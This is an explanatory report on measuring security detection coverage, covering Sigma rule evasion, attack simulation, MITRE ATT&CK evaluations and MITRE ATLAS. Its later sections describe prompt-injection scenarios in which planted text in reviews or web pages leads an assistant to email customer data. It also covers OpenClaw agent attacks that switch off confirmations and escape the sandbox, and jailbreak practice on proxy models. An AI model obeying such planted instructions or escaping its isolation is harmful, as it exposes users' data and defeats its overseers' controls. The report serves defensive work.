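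The choice of source texts can also inflate scores, even if the model makes no mistakes. Atomic Red Team consists of tests that defenders wrote to check their own detection, and some rule authors probably used the same tests when writing their rules. Undocumented attack methods are missing from the catalogue and often from the rules as well.

A language model can also write the summary for managers, through a downloadable add-on for ChatGPT. The summary doesn't affect the scores, but it could misreport them, so someone should check it against the spreadsheet.

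In earlier work on ambiguous techniques, the centre also used an AI model to score log sources. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) describes six measures: how rich the data is, how much volume it creates, how quickly it arrives, how hard it is to evade, how many implementations it can reveal, and how much it shows about intent. Researchers first scored sources by hand, then gave the model detailed scoring instructions, background documents and lists of candidates to limit invented answers and drift. Cunningham and Feffer report that the model reproduced the manual analysis and extended it to more combinations than people could have scored. The additional scores are harder to trust because there are no manual scores to compare them with.

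### The 144-rule case study

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has applied the method to 144 Sigma rules that use the Windows Security log. Its *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of detection. A second part of the study used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government. According to the centre's *Blog Posts* page, this part found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in the robustness and signal precision of Windows rules.

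The method's own developers produced this evidence, and it covers rules for only one log. Some implementations leave few traces in the Windows Security log but appear in Sysmon, so a company that collects both might have smaller gaps. The study provides stronger evidence that labels are a poor guide to depth than of how much a typical company misses.

### Evading rules with small changes

The best independent evidence on robustness is older than the calculator. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tested all 292 Sigma rules that searched for suspicious new processes on Windows in February 2021. For each rule, they carried out the activity it describes on a Windows 10 computer, checked that the rule matched, and then tried to do the same thing without triggering that rule or any other Sigma rule.

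| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaded completely | 110 | 38% |
| Evaded in part | 19 | 7% |
| Evasion seemed possible but unconfirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Rule didn't work as intended | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

The first two rows show that attackers can evade at least 44% of the rules. If all 51 unconfirmed cases were also evadable, the share would be 62%.

Every evasion changed only the text of a command. The researchers inserted characters that the computer ignores, substituted equivalent ones, left out optional ones, reordered the command's options, or wrote a value in a different notation. These changes worked because the rules relied heavily on the command line, which accounted for 45% of their search expressions. Implementation coverage therefore needs a robustness score alongside it. An attacker who makes one of these changes is normally still using the same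 implementation, so a rule could get credit for detecting it and still miss the attack.

The rules are more than five years old and Sigma now has many more, so the share may have changed. The test also assumed an attacker who can freely alter the command. But the attacker doesn't need to know about the rule, because ordinary variation in how people type a command can have the same effect. Attackers who do want to avoid Sigma's rules can download them and test against them. Uetz and colleagues think it is practically impossible to fix the rules by adding every variation.

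The program AMIDES runs alongside the ordinary rules and searches for events that resemble a rule without matching it. It strips out characters that attackers commonly insert, splits each command into words and gives more weight to rare words. It then trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on the search terms in the rules and on commands from the company's normal activity, so the company doesn't need recorded attacks. When a new command is closer to the rules than to normal activity, AMIDES raises an alert and lists the ten rules that the attacker most likely evaded.

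The test used four weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users. AMIDES trained on the first two weeks, then processed about 74 million harmless events from the other two and 512 evasions the researchers had made. It detected 358 evasions, or 70%, with no false alarms. AMIDES ranked the evaded rule first for 63% of the detected evasions and in the top ten for 95%. At a more sensitive setting, it detected 75% of evasions, but only about one alert in ten was real.

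The absence of false alarms is partly due to the data. The events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as PDF viewers, and only 266 different program names appeared in four weeks. Developers' and administrators' computers run a much wider range of commands, some of which look like attacks. Undetected evasions in the training data also weakened the results, so Uetz and colleagues recommend checking the data before training. An attacker might also get past AMIDES by padding a command with words that are common in normal activity.

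### Scoring a rule for indirect prompt injection

A team can apply the same method by hand to an AI system. In this invented example, the travel company's booking assistant reads text from several sources, and a third party could plant instructions in any of them. The company has two rules. The wording rule searches uploaded documents and web pages for phrases that tell an assistant to disregard its instructions. The email rule raises an alert when the assistant writes to an address that is in neither the customer's request nor the company's address book.

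| How the planted text arrives | Wording rule | Email rule |
|---|---|---|
| A document the customer uploads | Yes | Yes |
| A web page the assistant opens | Yes | Yes |
| An email in an inbox the assistant reads | No | Yes |
| A hotel review in the company's database | No | Yes |
| A reply from a partner's booking system | No | Yes |
| Words inside a photo | No | Yes |
| A note the assistant saved in an earlier conversation | No | Yes |
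| **Implementation coverage** | **2/7 (29%)** | **7/7 (100%)** |

The email rule gets a perfect score because it doesn't depend on how the text arrived. But it only detects injections that make the assistant send an email, and planted text could also make the assistant change a booking or recommend a fraudulent hotel. If the team counts every combination of the seven routes and three aims, there are 21 implementations. The wording rule then detects 6 of them (29%), the email rule 7 (33%), and the two together 11 (52%). The email rule's score falls from 100% to 33% only because the list is longer. The longer list fits Feffer's definition better, since sending an email and changing a booking are different interactions with the system.

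The wording rule has low robustness because attackers can paraphrase. "Yes" in its column means only that the rule searches text from that source. Its signal precision is probably fairly good, since travel documents rarely tell an assistant to ignore its instructions. The email rule is harder to avoid, although an attacker could have the assistant put stolen data in a web address instead of an email. The email rule would also raise a false alarm whenever the assistant emails a new hotel for a customer.

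### What the method needs for AI systems

The centre's calculator can't do this scoring with the parts Feffer describes. Its catalogue draws on ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team rather than ATLAS, and its field mappings cover Sysmon and the Windows Security log. Those logs might show a program that an AI agent started on a Windows computer, but they don't record prompts, retrieved documents or an assistant's replies. To score rules for a chatbot, a team would have to list the implementations itself and map them to the fields in its own AI logs. That mapping would be harder to share than the Windows one because AI gateways differ in what they record, whereas the Windows Security log has the same fields in every company.

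The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's attack scenarios could supply some of the raw material for the missing catalogue, as the Atomic Red Team tests did for Windows. In May 2026, the centre reported that it had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS and had written its first scenarios for staging attacks on AI systems. The scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots, with code that lets a tester choose the model. The centre plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating staged attacks.

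A catalogue for AI systems would also have to record which implementations apply to which products. An assistant that can't read email can't be attacked through email, and connecting it to a new source of text adds a route for attacks. Scoring every company against the full list would lower some companies' scores for missing attacks that can't reach their products. But if each company made its own list, it could raise its score by leaving out the routes its rules miss.

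## Testing rules with staged attacks

A detection rule can look correct and still fail because a log has stopped arriving or a field has been renamed. The surest way to check a rule is to stage an attack and see whether it triggers an alert. Teams do this with single scripted tests, with software that simulates many attacks automatically, and in exercises that attackers and defenders run together.

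### One test at a time

Atomic Red Team, one of the sources for MITRE's implementation catalogue, is a common place to find scripted tests. Each test carries out one ATT&CK technique in one way, usually with a few commands. To check a rule for scheduled tasks, an engineer might run a test that creates a harmless task with `schtasks.exe` on a spare computer, then look for the event in the central log store and for an alert. If the event is there but the alert isn't, the rule is probably at fault. If neither is there, the problem is earlier, perhaps in a Windows setting or the program that forwards the logs.

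A passed test shows that the whole detection path worked on one computer, on one day, for one way of carrying out the technique. It is not evidence that the rule would detect a task created through the Registry, or an attack on a laptop that doesn't forward its logs.

Replaying recorded events through a rule takes less work than staging an attack. Elastic (2025) does this automatically with sample data before it releases a rule. Replaying catches mistakes in the rule's logic, but it can't reveal a broken log feed, because the recorded events already have the right fields. For serious new flaws, Elastic also attacks its own test machines. After a researcher disclosed flaws in CUPS, the printing software in most versions of Linux, Elastic's engineers ran exploits for those flaws, and Elastic's rules detected all 33 attempts.

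Many techniques have no ready-made test. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) picked out 42 techniques that healthcare organisations should detect first. Atomic Red Team had tests for 43% of them and Sigma had rules for 29%, so a hospital would have to write most of the tests and rules itself.

### Simulating attacks automatically

Attack simulation software runs a large library of harmless attacks on a schedule. After each attack, software from the vendor Picus queries the customer's log store and security products and matches the results to the attack. It can then list the attacks that left no log and those that left a log but raised no alert.

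Picus, which publishes totals for its customers each year, ran more than 338 million simulations on working company systems in the first half of 2026. The companies logged 58% of the attacks and raised alerts for 14%, according to Infosec Conferences' *What 338 Million Attack Simulations Reveal About Enterprise Defenses* (2026). If every alert came from a logged attack, about 24% of logged attacks (14/58) raised an alert. A year earlier, the share logged was slightly lower, at 54%, and the share that raised alerts was the same, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*.

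Security products blocked 69% of the simulated attacks, so many of the 86% that raised no alert would still have failed. Alerts are less urgent for blocked attacks than for those that get through. They matter most once an attacker has logged in, and the products blocked only 37% of attackers' actions after that point, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*. Picus sells a remedy for these gaps, and its customers may not be typical companies.

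The main advantage of simulated attacks is that a team can repeat them. NetSPI, a security testing company, has heard many stories of products that blocked researchers' activity one week and allowed it the next. A single test in the first week would have recorded a pass and missed the change, which weekly simulations would have found. However, the library contains only attacks the vendor knows about. A team can also raise its score by writing rules that match details specific to the simulations, such as their file names.

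### A purple-team exercise

Neither method shows whether anybody would respond to the alert, but purple teaming partly does. The attackers (the "red team") carry out each step while the defenders (the "blue team") sit with them and record what they detect. NetSPI, which sells such exercises, recommends tracking logging, detection, alerting, response and prevention separately for every procedure.

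Suppose the travel company runs a ten-step exercise in which attackers break into its office network, steal the key to its AI model and use the model for fraud. The attackers announce each step and note the time. The defenders check whether the step appears in the logs, whether it triggered an alert and whether an analyst opened that alert. If a security product blocks a step, the defenders record the block and let the step through so that they can test the remaining steps.

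| Step | What the attacker does | Blocked | Logged | Alert | Investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets an employee to open a file that starts a script | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Creates a scheduled task to keep the script running | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Lists the company's user accounts | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Copies passwords from the computer's memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
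| 5 | Logs in to a developer's computer with a stolen password | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Finds an API key in a settings file | No | No | No | No |
| 7 | Sends the key to an outside server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Uses the key from an unfamiliar network address | No | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | Sends twelve jailbreak prompts through the gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Has the model write fake messages from a bank | No | Yes | No | No |

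The logs recorded nine of the ten steps, six of those nine raised an alert, and analysts investigated five of the six:

$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{6}{9}\times\frac{5}{6}=\frac{5}{10}$$

The failures need different fixes. The company keeps no record of who reads its settings files, so no rule could have detected step 6. Steps 3, 8 and 10 are in the logs but have no working rule. A rule for step 8 would be fairly easy to write, while one for step 10 would have to tell fake bank messages from real business writing. The rule for step 2 worked, and a heatmap would show its technique as covered, but the analyst closed the alert because ordinary software creates tasks all day.

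Multiplying the rates at each stage also gives the share of steps caught in larger exercises. If the logs record 90% of steps, rules match 70% of those, and analysts investigate 80% of the resulting alerts, the team catches only about half of the steps (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 50.4%). Perfecting the rules would help most, raising the total to 72%, compared with 63% for perfect investigation and 56% for perfect logging.

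A defender who catches only half the steps of an attack can still have a good chance of discovering it. If each step had an independent 50% chance of discovery, an attacker would complete ten steps undiscovered about once in a thousand attempts. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a missing log or an overloaded analyst can leave several steps in a row undetected. It also matters which steps the team catches. The team in the example investigated step 1, which might have ended a real attack. A team that caught only the last five steps would have the same score, but it would already have lost its passwords.

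### When the defenders don't know

Analysts in a purple-team exercise know that an attack is under way, so they probably investigate more alerts than usual. An unannounced red-team exercise avoids this problem. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of two such exercises, which it had run at the same time and with similar methods against a government services organisation and a water utility.

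The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes staged attacks on two organisations with different results. At the government services organisation, thousands of false alarms buried the alerts the red team triggered, and analysts dismissed one real alert because they couldn't find out who owned the server. The red team read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them, and nobody had. The water utility's security operations centre detected the malicious files as they ran and isolated the affected computers within 2 to 20 minutes. To test the rest of the network, CISA had insiders at the utility run its program on a chosen computer. The red team then also took control of the utility's main user directory, so the utility's good detection result applies mostly to the first stage of the attack.

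CISA attributed the gap to people and processes. Two organisations are a small sample, but their results show how much the last factor in the multiplication can vary. An exercise that only checked whether an alert appeared would have given the government services organisation credit for the alert its analysts dismissed.

### What ten tests can prove

After repairing its rules, the travel company runs ten new tests and eight raise an alert. It would be natural to report 80% detection, but with so few tests the true rate could be much higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

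$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of tests detected, $n$ is the number of tests, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Tests detected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

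A team that detects half of attacks could therefore score eight out of ten, and so could one that detects nearly all of them. Eight out of ten also isn't strong evidence of improvement over six out of ten, because the two intervals overlap heavily. If the team had rerun the same ten tests, it would have learned that two specific repairs had worked, but little about attacks it hadn't tried.

The formula is valid only if the tests are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and they almost never are. Engineers choose tests that are available and safe to run, and several tests may depend on the same log. Elastic's 33 detections in 33 attempts give an interval of 90% to 100%, but that interval applies only to similar attempts. Running one script a hundred times can narrow the interval without adding any evidence about a second script.

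### MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

The best-known public tests of detection products are MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE runs the same staged intrusion against each one. To prepare, according to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, one MITRE team studies a real hacking group, another recreates its methods in an attack on a model company network, and a third works out what defenders should be able to detect.

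MITRE grades how well the product recognised each step. The lowest grade, "none", means the product recorded no data on the step. "Telemetry" means it recorded the event without flagging it, and "general" means it flagged the event as malicious without explaining why. "Tactic" means it also identified the attacker's goal, and "technique" means it identified the method too.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 16,400 detection results from the evaluation's first four rounds. The products tested were endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems, which monitor individual computers.

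| Round (hacking groups imitated) | Vendors | Steps | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (APT3) | 12 | 136 | 51 |
| 2019 (APT29) | 21 | 134 | 53 |
| 2020 (Carbanak and FIN7) | 29 | 174 | 46 |
| 2022 (Wizard Spider and Sandworm) | 30 | 109 | 46 |

They calculated two scores for each product and for each technique:

$$\text{visibility}=\frac{\text{steps recorded}}{\text{all steps}}\qquad\text{analytic coverage}=\frac{\text{steps flagged as malicious}}{\text{steps recorded}}$$

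Analytic coverage counts only the steps a product recorded, so it has to be read together with visibility. In the 2020 round, average visibility was 81% and average analytic coverage was 70%, so products flagged roughly 56% of all steps. FireEye recorded 78% of steps, slightly below average, but flagged 90% of those, or about 71% of all steps.

CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection coverage across the 20 steps of the 2020 round, but Shen and colleagues point out that those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of the smaller steps and raised no alarm for another 88, so it raised alarms for 64 of 174, or 37%.

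By 2022 average analytic coverage had risen to 86%, though the attacks were different and MITRE had changed its counting rules.

In the 2020 round, every product recorded "archive collected data", in which an attacker packs stolen files together before sending them out, but only one of 30 did in 2022. The 2022 round wasn't harder in general, since average visibility was about 80% in both. Shen and colleagues conclude that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring coverage, because one technique can involve entirely different procedures. They recommend counting something closer to implementations, as MITRE's new calculator does. This is the most extreme case in their data, and most techniques won't vary as much, but it shows that passing a single test is a poor reason to mark a technique as covered.

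The evaluations also included protection tests, in which products could block the attack. In one test, a Word document downloaded and ran malware, and 21 of 22 products blocked it. In another, which only copied a disk and the Windows Registry, 12 of 22 blocked the attack. Those two actions had been part of a longer attack in the detection round, and Shen and colleagues think that products lacked the context to classify them in isolation. The actions were also stealthier than most, which may explain part of the drop. A product that connects related events may fail a single scripted test and still detect the same action during a full intrusion.

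In these four rounds, MITRE did not report how many false alarms the products raised, so a product that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. MITRE added false-positive rates in the 2024 round.

### The 2025 round and after

The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. According to MITRE (2025), it was the first round to include attacks on cloud systems. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the vendors, so vendors produce their own rankings in their marketing.

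Several vendors reported 100% detection coverage but counted it differently. Sophos had full coverage, with the top grade for 86 of 90 sub-steps, according to SME Channels' *Sophos XDR Delivers 100% Detection in MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise 2025 Evaluation*. Trend Micro (2025) reported 100% analytic coverage "after configuration change", meaning its staff had adjusted the product during the test. Cybereason reported 100% across "meaningful substeps", which excluded those it considered noise.

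*MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, a commentary from the market research firm Forrester, describes the alerts and blocked activity that analysts would have had to deal with. Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds of alerts, though many had low or medium severity. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated only a handful per scenario by grouping related events into cases. In a test made up entirely of harmless activity, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE designed the attacks, but it dropped a protection test on tampering with login systems because the attack was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. The same problem left 21 techniques without vendor rules in Virkud and colleagues' study.

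The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's tests fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among those that left. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that MITRE's chief technology officer conceded the team may have made the 2025 test too hard. The security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 round.

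The vendors Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a new testing programme from the British company SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027. PIVOT follows each attack to its end and separates products that stopped the attacker early from those that raised an alert while the attacker carried on. A count of detected steps doesn't show this difference.

### When the target is a language model

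A team has to repeat each staged attack on a language model, because the model may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. Most products choose each word partly at random, whereas a scripted test on Windows usually gives the same result each time. If an injection works one time in five, a single test will miss it 80% of the time, and all ten of ten tests will miss it about 11% of the time. Even twenty failures in a row leave a 95% interval of 0% to 16% for the success rate. That range matters because an instruction planted in a hotel review gets a new chance to work with every customer who asks about the hotel.

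The result of each run also needs a more careful label that separates refusals, filter blocks and alerts. In a refusal, the model itself declines to comply. A filter is a separate program that blocks a prompt, an answer or an action. An alert is a message to the SOC, and it can appear whether or not the attack succeeded.

Suppose a hotel review in the travel company's database contains instructions for the assistant to email the customer's booking details to a stranger. The team asks the assistant about that hotel twenty times. The company's email rule searches the mail server's log of sent messages.

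| Outcome | Runs | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refused or ignored the instruction | 11 | 0 |
| The assistant tried to send the email, but a filter blocked it | 3 | 0 |
| The assistant sent the email | 6 | 5 |

The rule detected 5 of the 6 emails sent, a recall of 83% with an interval of 44% to 97%. It missed the email in which the assistant put the stranger's address in the copy field, which the rule doesn't check. The attack succeeded in 6 of 20 runs, or 30%. Reporting that the company detected 5 of 20 attacks (25%) would count runs with no email to find as misses by the rule. Reporting that it stopped or detected 19 of 20 (95%) would count the model's refusals as successes for the rule.

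Keeping these rates separate matters because they change for different reasons. If the provider replaces the model with one that follows planted instructions more often, the success rate goes up even if the travel company changes nothing, while the rule's recall may stay the same. Testers who had recorded only "safe" or "unsafe" would have to start again.

The eleven refusals are also evidence of an attack, since somebody planted that review. But a refusal looks like any other answer in a log that records only times, keys and filter decisions. To raise an alert, the team would need the text of the review or the reply.

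### Tools for staging attacks on AI systems

Some tools already automate parts of this work. MITRE's first attack scenarios for AI systems are scripts for Ansible, a program that sets up computers automatically (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Testers can choose the model, so a team could run one scenario against two models to see whether its detection rules depend on how a particular model behaves.

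Promptfoo is an open-source program that sends attack prompts to an application and evaluates the responses. Its documentation page *MITRE ATLAS* describes a preset that selects tests by ATLAS tactic. The preset has checks for 15 of the 16 tactics and labels the remaining one, "AI model access", as a coverage gap. That tactic concerns how an attacker gains access to a model, so the preset has no direct check for the stolen key.

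The 15 tactics with checks should be read with the same caution as filled cells on a heatmap. For "resource development", in which an attacker builds or buys what an attack requires, Promptfoo checks whether the application refuses requests about cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. A chatbot that refuses to discuss drugs passes, but this is hardly evidence about an attacker who is buying servers. The checks also examine the application's behaviour, not the SOC's alerts, so a team testing its rules has to compare the time of each attack with its own alert records.

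In *Using Splunk to Develop Local LLM MCP Mitre Atlas Detections*, Soto, a researcher at Splunk, built a test lab with a small open model, Llama 3.2, and a server that connects models to tools. The model ran on Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own computer. Soto used Promptfoo to attack the model and the server, sent the logs to Splunk, and wrote rules there for ATLAS techniques.

The first obstacle was that Ollama's logs usually don't contain prompts and arrive as plain text with no fixed fields. Soto had to install a particular version of Ollama, turn on its most detailed logging and write scripts to convert the output. Setting up the lab revealed a blind spot before any rule was written, because a company that runs Ollama with its default settings would have nothing for a prompt rule to search.

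The rules are examples and would need more work before a SOC could use them. The prompt-injection rule matches any ten-minute period in which a log message contains a word such as "ignore" or "system", or a single square bracket. A rule meant to catch attackers who try to run up computing costs counts messages that mention processors or memory, which Ollama writes during ordinary use. Soto doesn't report how often either rule matches harmless activity. A rule written from the logs of a staged attack will match that attack, so a harder test would run it on a week of normal traffic with a few new attacks mixed in.

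## How well MITRE ATLAS describes abuse of language models

Soto's test rules have ATLAS labels, so a team could use them to colour an ATLAS heatmap as it would with ATT&CK labels. The resulting coverage percentage would depend on how MITRE divides up attacks on AI systems, which abuses it leaves out and how quickly ATLAS changes.

### Tactics, techniques and maturity

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, defines 16 tactics. Fourteen, such as "initial access" and "impact", have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are only in ATLAS. "AI model access" covers how an attacker reaches a model, whether by querying a public service or by obtaining the model's parameters. "AI attack staging" covers preparing an attack on a particular model, for instance by training a substitute to practise on.

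Each tactic has techniques, and some techniques have sub-techniques. "LLM prompt injection" (AML.T0051) has three: direct, indirect, and triggered injection. A triggered injection stays inactive until a user's action or an event in the victim's systems activates it. ATLAS also contains case studies, which describe an incident or a researcher's demonstration as a series of techniques, and mitigations, which MITRE defines as concepts and technologies that can prevent an attack from succeeding.

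Since September 2025, every technique has also had a maturity label, which shows how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE defines three levels:

| Label | Evidence | Example from the July 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It worked in a research or academic setting | Cost harvesting, in which an attacker runs up the victim's computing bill |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | Indirect prompt injection |
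| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident | Valid accounts, which includes stolen API keys |

A single incident is enough for a technique to be labeled "realized", so the label doesn't show how common the technique is. Some labels also look too low. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing as only "feasible", although the entry cites a fake video of a finance chief that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The definition may explain this, because it requires an attack on an AI system and Arup's fraudsters deceived a person. The ATLAS website now lets users filter the matrix by maturity, but a team that kept only the "realized" techniques would lose both deepfake phishing and indirect prompt injection from its heatmap.

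### A total that grew by half in eight months

In September 2025, ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. By November it had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. MITRE's May 2026 data file has 101 techniques. That number probably leaves out sub-techniques, because the total with them was already 140 in November.

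The number of techniques therefore rose by 53% in eight months, while ATT&CK's rose by 5% in the year to October 2026. If a team's rules had covered 20 ATLAS techniques throughout, its coverage would have fallen from 30% to 20%, so an ATLAS percentage is hard to interpret unless the team names the release. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter. The July release added at least one more sub-technique, in which an attacker alters the template that a downloadable model uses to assemble its prompts.

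Much of ATLAS's growth concerns agents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques in autumn 2025. They include planting false information in an agent's memory, changing its settings and stealing the passwords and keys in its configuration files. In October 2025 MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, "lateral movement", partly because agents often have wider permissions than ordinary users. Cisco's criticism that ATLAS gives agents limited treatment is therefore at least partly out of date, though its other criticism, about harmful content, is less so.

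### One click on a malicious link

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer and connected services without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) examined four attacks on it that security researchers had reported between 25 January and 3 February, and published the results on 9 February. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read the passwords stored behind them and ran commands through the chat window. In another, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a public registry, and exploited software flaws to make the skill look trustworthy. It had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose hidden text gave them lasting remote control of the agent.

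The remaining attack needs only a click on a link, and the techniques in MITRE's analysis fit each step of the attack. The last column below suggests events that a team could look for, and it isn't part of ATLAS.

| Step | ATLAS tactic | ATLAS technique | Event a rule could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user opens a link to the attacker's page, which connects to the agent | Execution | User execution: malicious link | A connection to the agent from an outside website |
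| The page changes the agent's settings so that it stops asking for confirmation | Defense evasion | Modify AI agent configuration | A change to the confirmation setting |
| The agent runs commands outside its isolated environment | Privilege escalation | Escape to host | A program that the agent starts directly on the computer |

ATLAS describes this attack well. An analyst who sees one of these events can look up its technique and work out what probably came before and what may follow. But ATLAS gave little help with defence, because it listed mitigations for all three techniques as "Still Under Investigation". The whole attack takes milliseconds, so an alert would help a team clean up afterwards but not stop the attack.

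MITRE also drew the four attacks as a graph to find techniques that several of them share. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools and changing its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these chokepoints that attackers rely on. Writing good rules for a few shared techniques is a better plan than filling as many cells of the ATLAS matrix as possible. But the evidence for these particular chokepoints is thin, because researchers carried out all four attacks and may not choose the same methods as criminals.

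### Comparing ATLAS with other lists

OWASP, a security foundation, publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications. It lists types of weakness, such as "improper output handling", in which an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it. ATLAS lists what attackers do, so the two catalogues can describe the same incident differently.

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP list and found substantial but uneven overlap. Some OWASP categories were underrepresented in ATLAS, and some weaknesses were specific to one type of input or output. The OWASP list left out attackers' preparations, which is unsurprising because it covers weaknesses that developers can fix, and developers can't stop attackers from preparing.

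The underrepresented categories are harder to interpret because MITRE's case studies aren't a random sample of attacks. Many come from researchers, who tend to publish what is new. Attacks in a category with few case studies might be rare, or so ordinary that nobody writes them up.

In a second comparison, Failure First, a project that tests AI models with adversarial scenarios, checked how many of 36 attack families each of six frameworks covered. ATLAS covered 22, the most. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications and its Top 10 for agents covered 19 each. Three automated testing tools, Garak, PyRIT and DeepTeam, covered three to five each.

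Failure First reports that ATLAS covers 22 of 36 families and gives this as 63%, but the correct figure is 61%. All six of its percentages fit a total of 35 families. It also reports that ten families appear in none of the frameworks but names only nine, so it may have added or dropped a family partway through.

The choice of families matters much more than this error. Failure First selected them itself, and 23 of the 36 need a robot body or reasoning about physical actions. One example is a jailbreak written for a drone that also works on a humanoid robot. That leaves 13, so at least nine of the 22 families that ATLAS covers must be among the 23. Failure First gives ATLAS partial credit for most of those through one generic technique, "craft adversarial data" (AML.T0043). The score shows a company that runs delivery drones how little ATLAS has on them, but it is a poor guide for a company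 with a chatbot.

### When the attacker is a customer

Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as a catalogue of threats to AI-enabled systems. A subscriber who asks a writing assistant for two hundred fake bank messages is not attacking the assistant, which works as its developers built it to.

A provider could choose from several entries to label the case, but none fits well. "Obtain capabilities: generative AI" (AML.T0016.002) covers criminals who acquire a model to write phishing messages, but it treats the model as a resource the criminal obtains. The provider sees only a new subscription. "External harms: financial harm" (AML.T0048.000) describes the result, but its parent technique is about someone who abuses access to a "victim system", and here the victims are the bank's customers. "LLM jailbreak" (AML.T0054) and "direct prompt injection" don't apply because the subscriber didn't have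 to bypass any safeguards. For someone who uses a model to write propaganda, the nearest entry is probably "societal harm", for which MITRE gives the example of exposing children to vulgar content.

A provider can't tell from any of these labels what to search for. Fraud, propaganda and harassment leave different traces, and a provider could mark "external harms" as covered on its heatmap with a rule for just one of them.

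Other catalogues, including MITRE's ATT&CK, cover some of what ATLAS leaves out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned into ATT&CK techniques. It uses ATT&CK because the account holders were using the model to attack ordinary computers. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted an ATT&CK category. However, ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI agent that runs the stages of an attack by itself and decides what to do next, and the use of such agents set the most dangerous accounts apart. Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

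MITRE also has a catalogue for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes as a shared structure for fraud and cybersecurity teams. A provider that used all three catalogues could describe what a fraudster or hacker did with the model's output, but it would still have to work out for itself how that customer's requests differ from other customers' requests.

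### Work on the attacker's own computer

Many ATLAS techniques take place where the victim has no logs. An attacker who wants to jailbreak the travel company's booking assistant can download a similar model, test hundreds of prompts on it and send the company only the one that works best. ATLAS calls the substitute a proxy model (AML.T0005) and the testing "verify attack" (AML.T0042). MITRE notes that this testing is hard to detect because the attacker needs very few queries or can use an offline copy.

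This kind of preparation can defeat the rule that counts blocked prompts, because an attacker whose first prompt gets past the filter may have made the failed attempts elsewhere.

Attackers don't always need a substitute model to practise on. Many companies rent the same few models, and MITRE warns that attackers can look for jailbreaks through a model's public interface and then use them on any application built on that model. The attacker would be practising on the provider's computers under an ordinary account. A travel company whose application uses the model would see nothing, but the provider might notice hundreds of failed jailbreaks. An empty cell under "AI attack staging" can therefore mean that an organisation has no way to see the activity, or that it could write a detection rule but hasn't.

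### Techniques too broad for one rule

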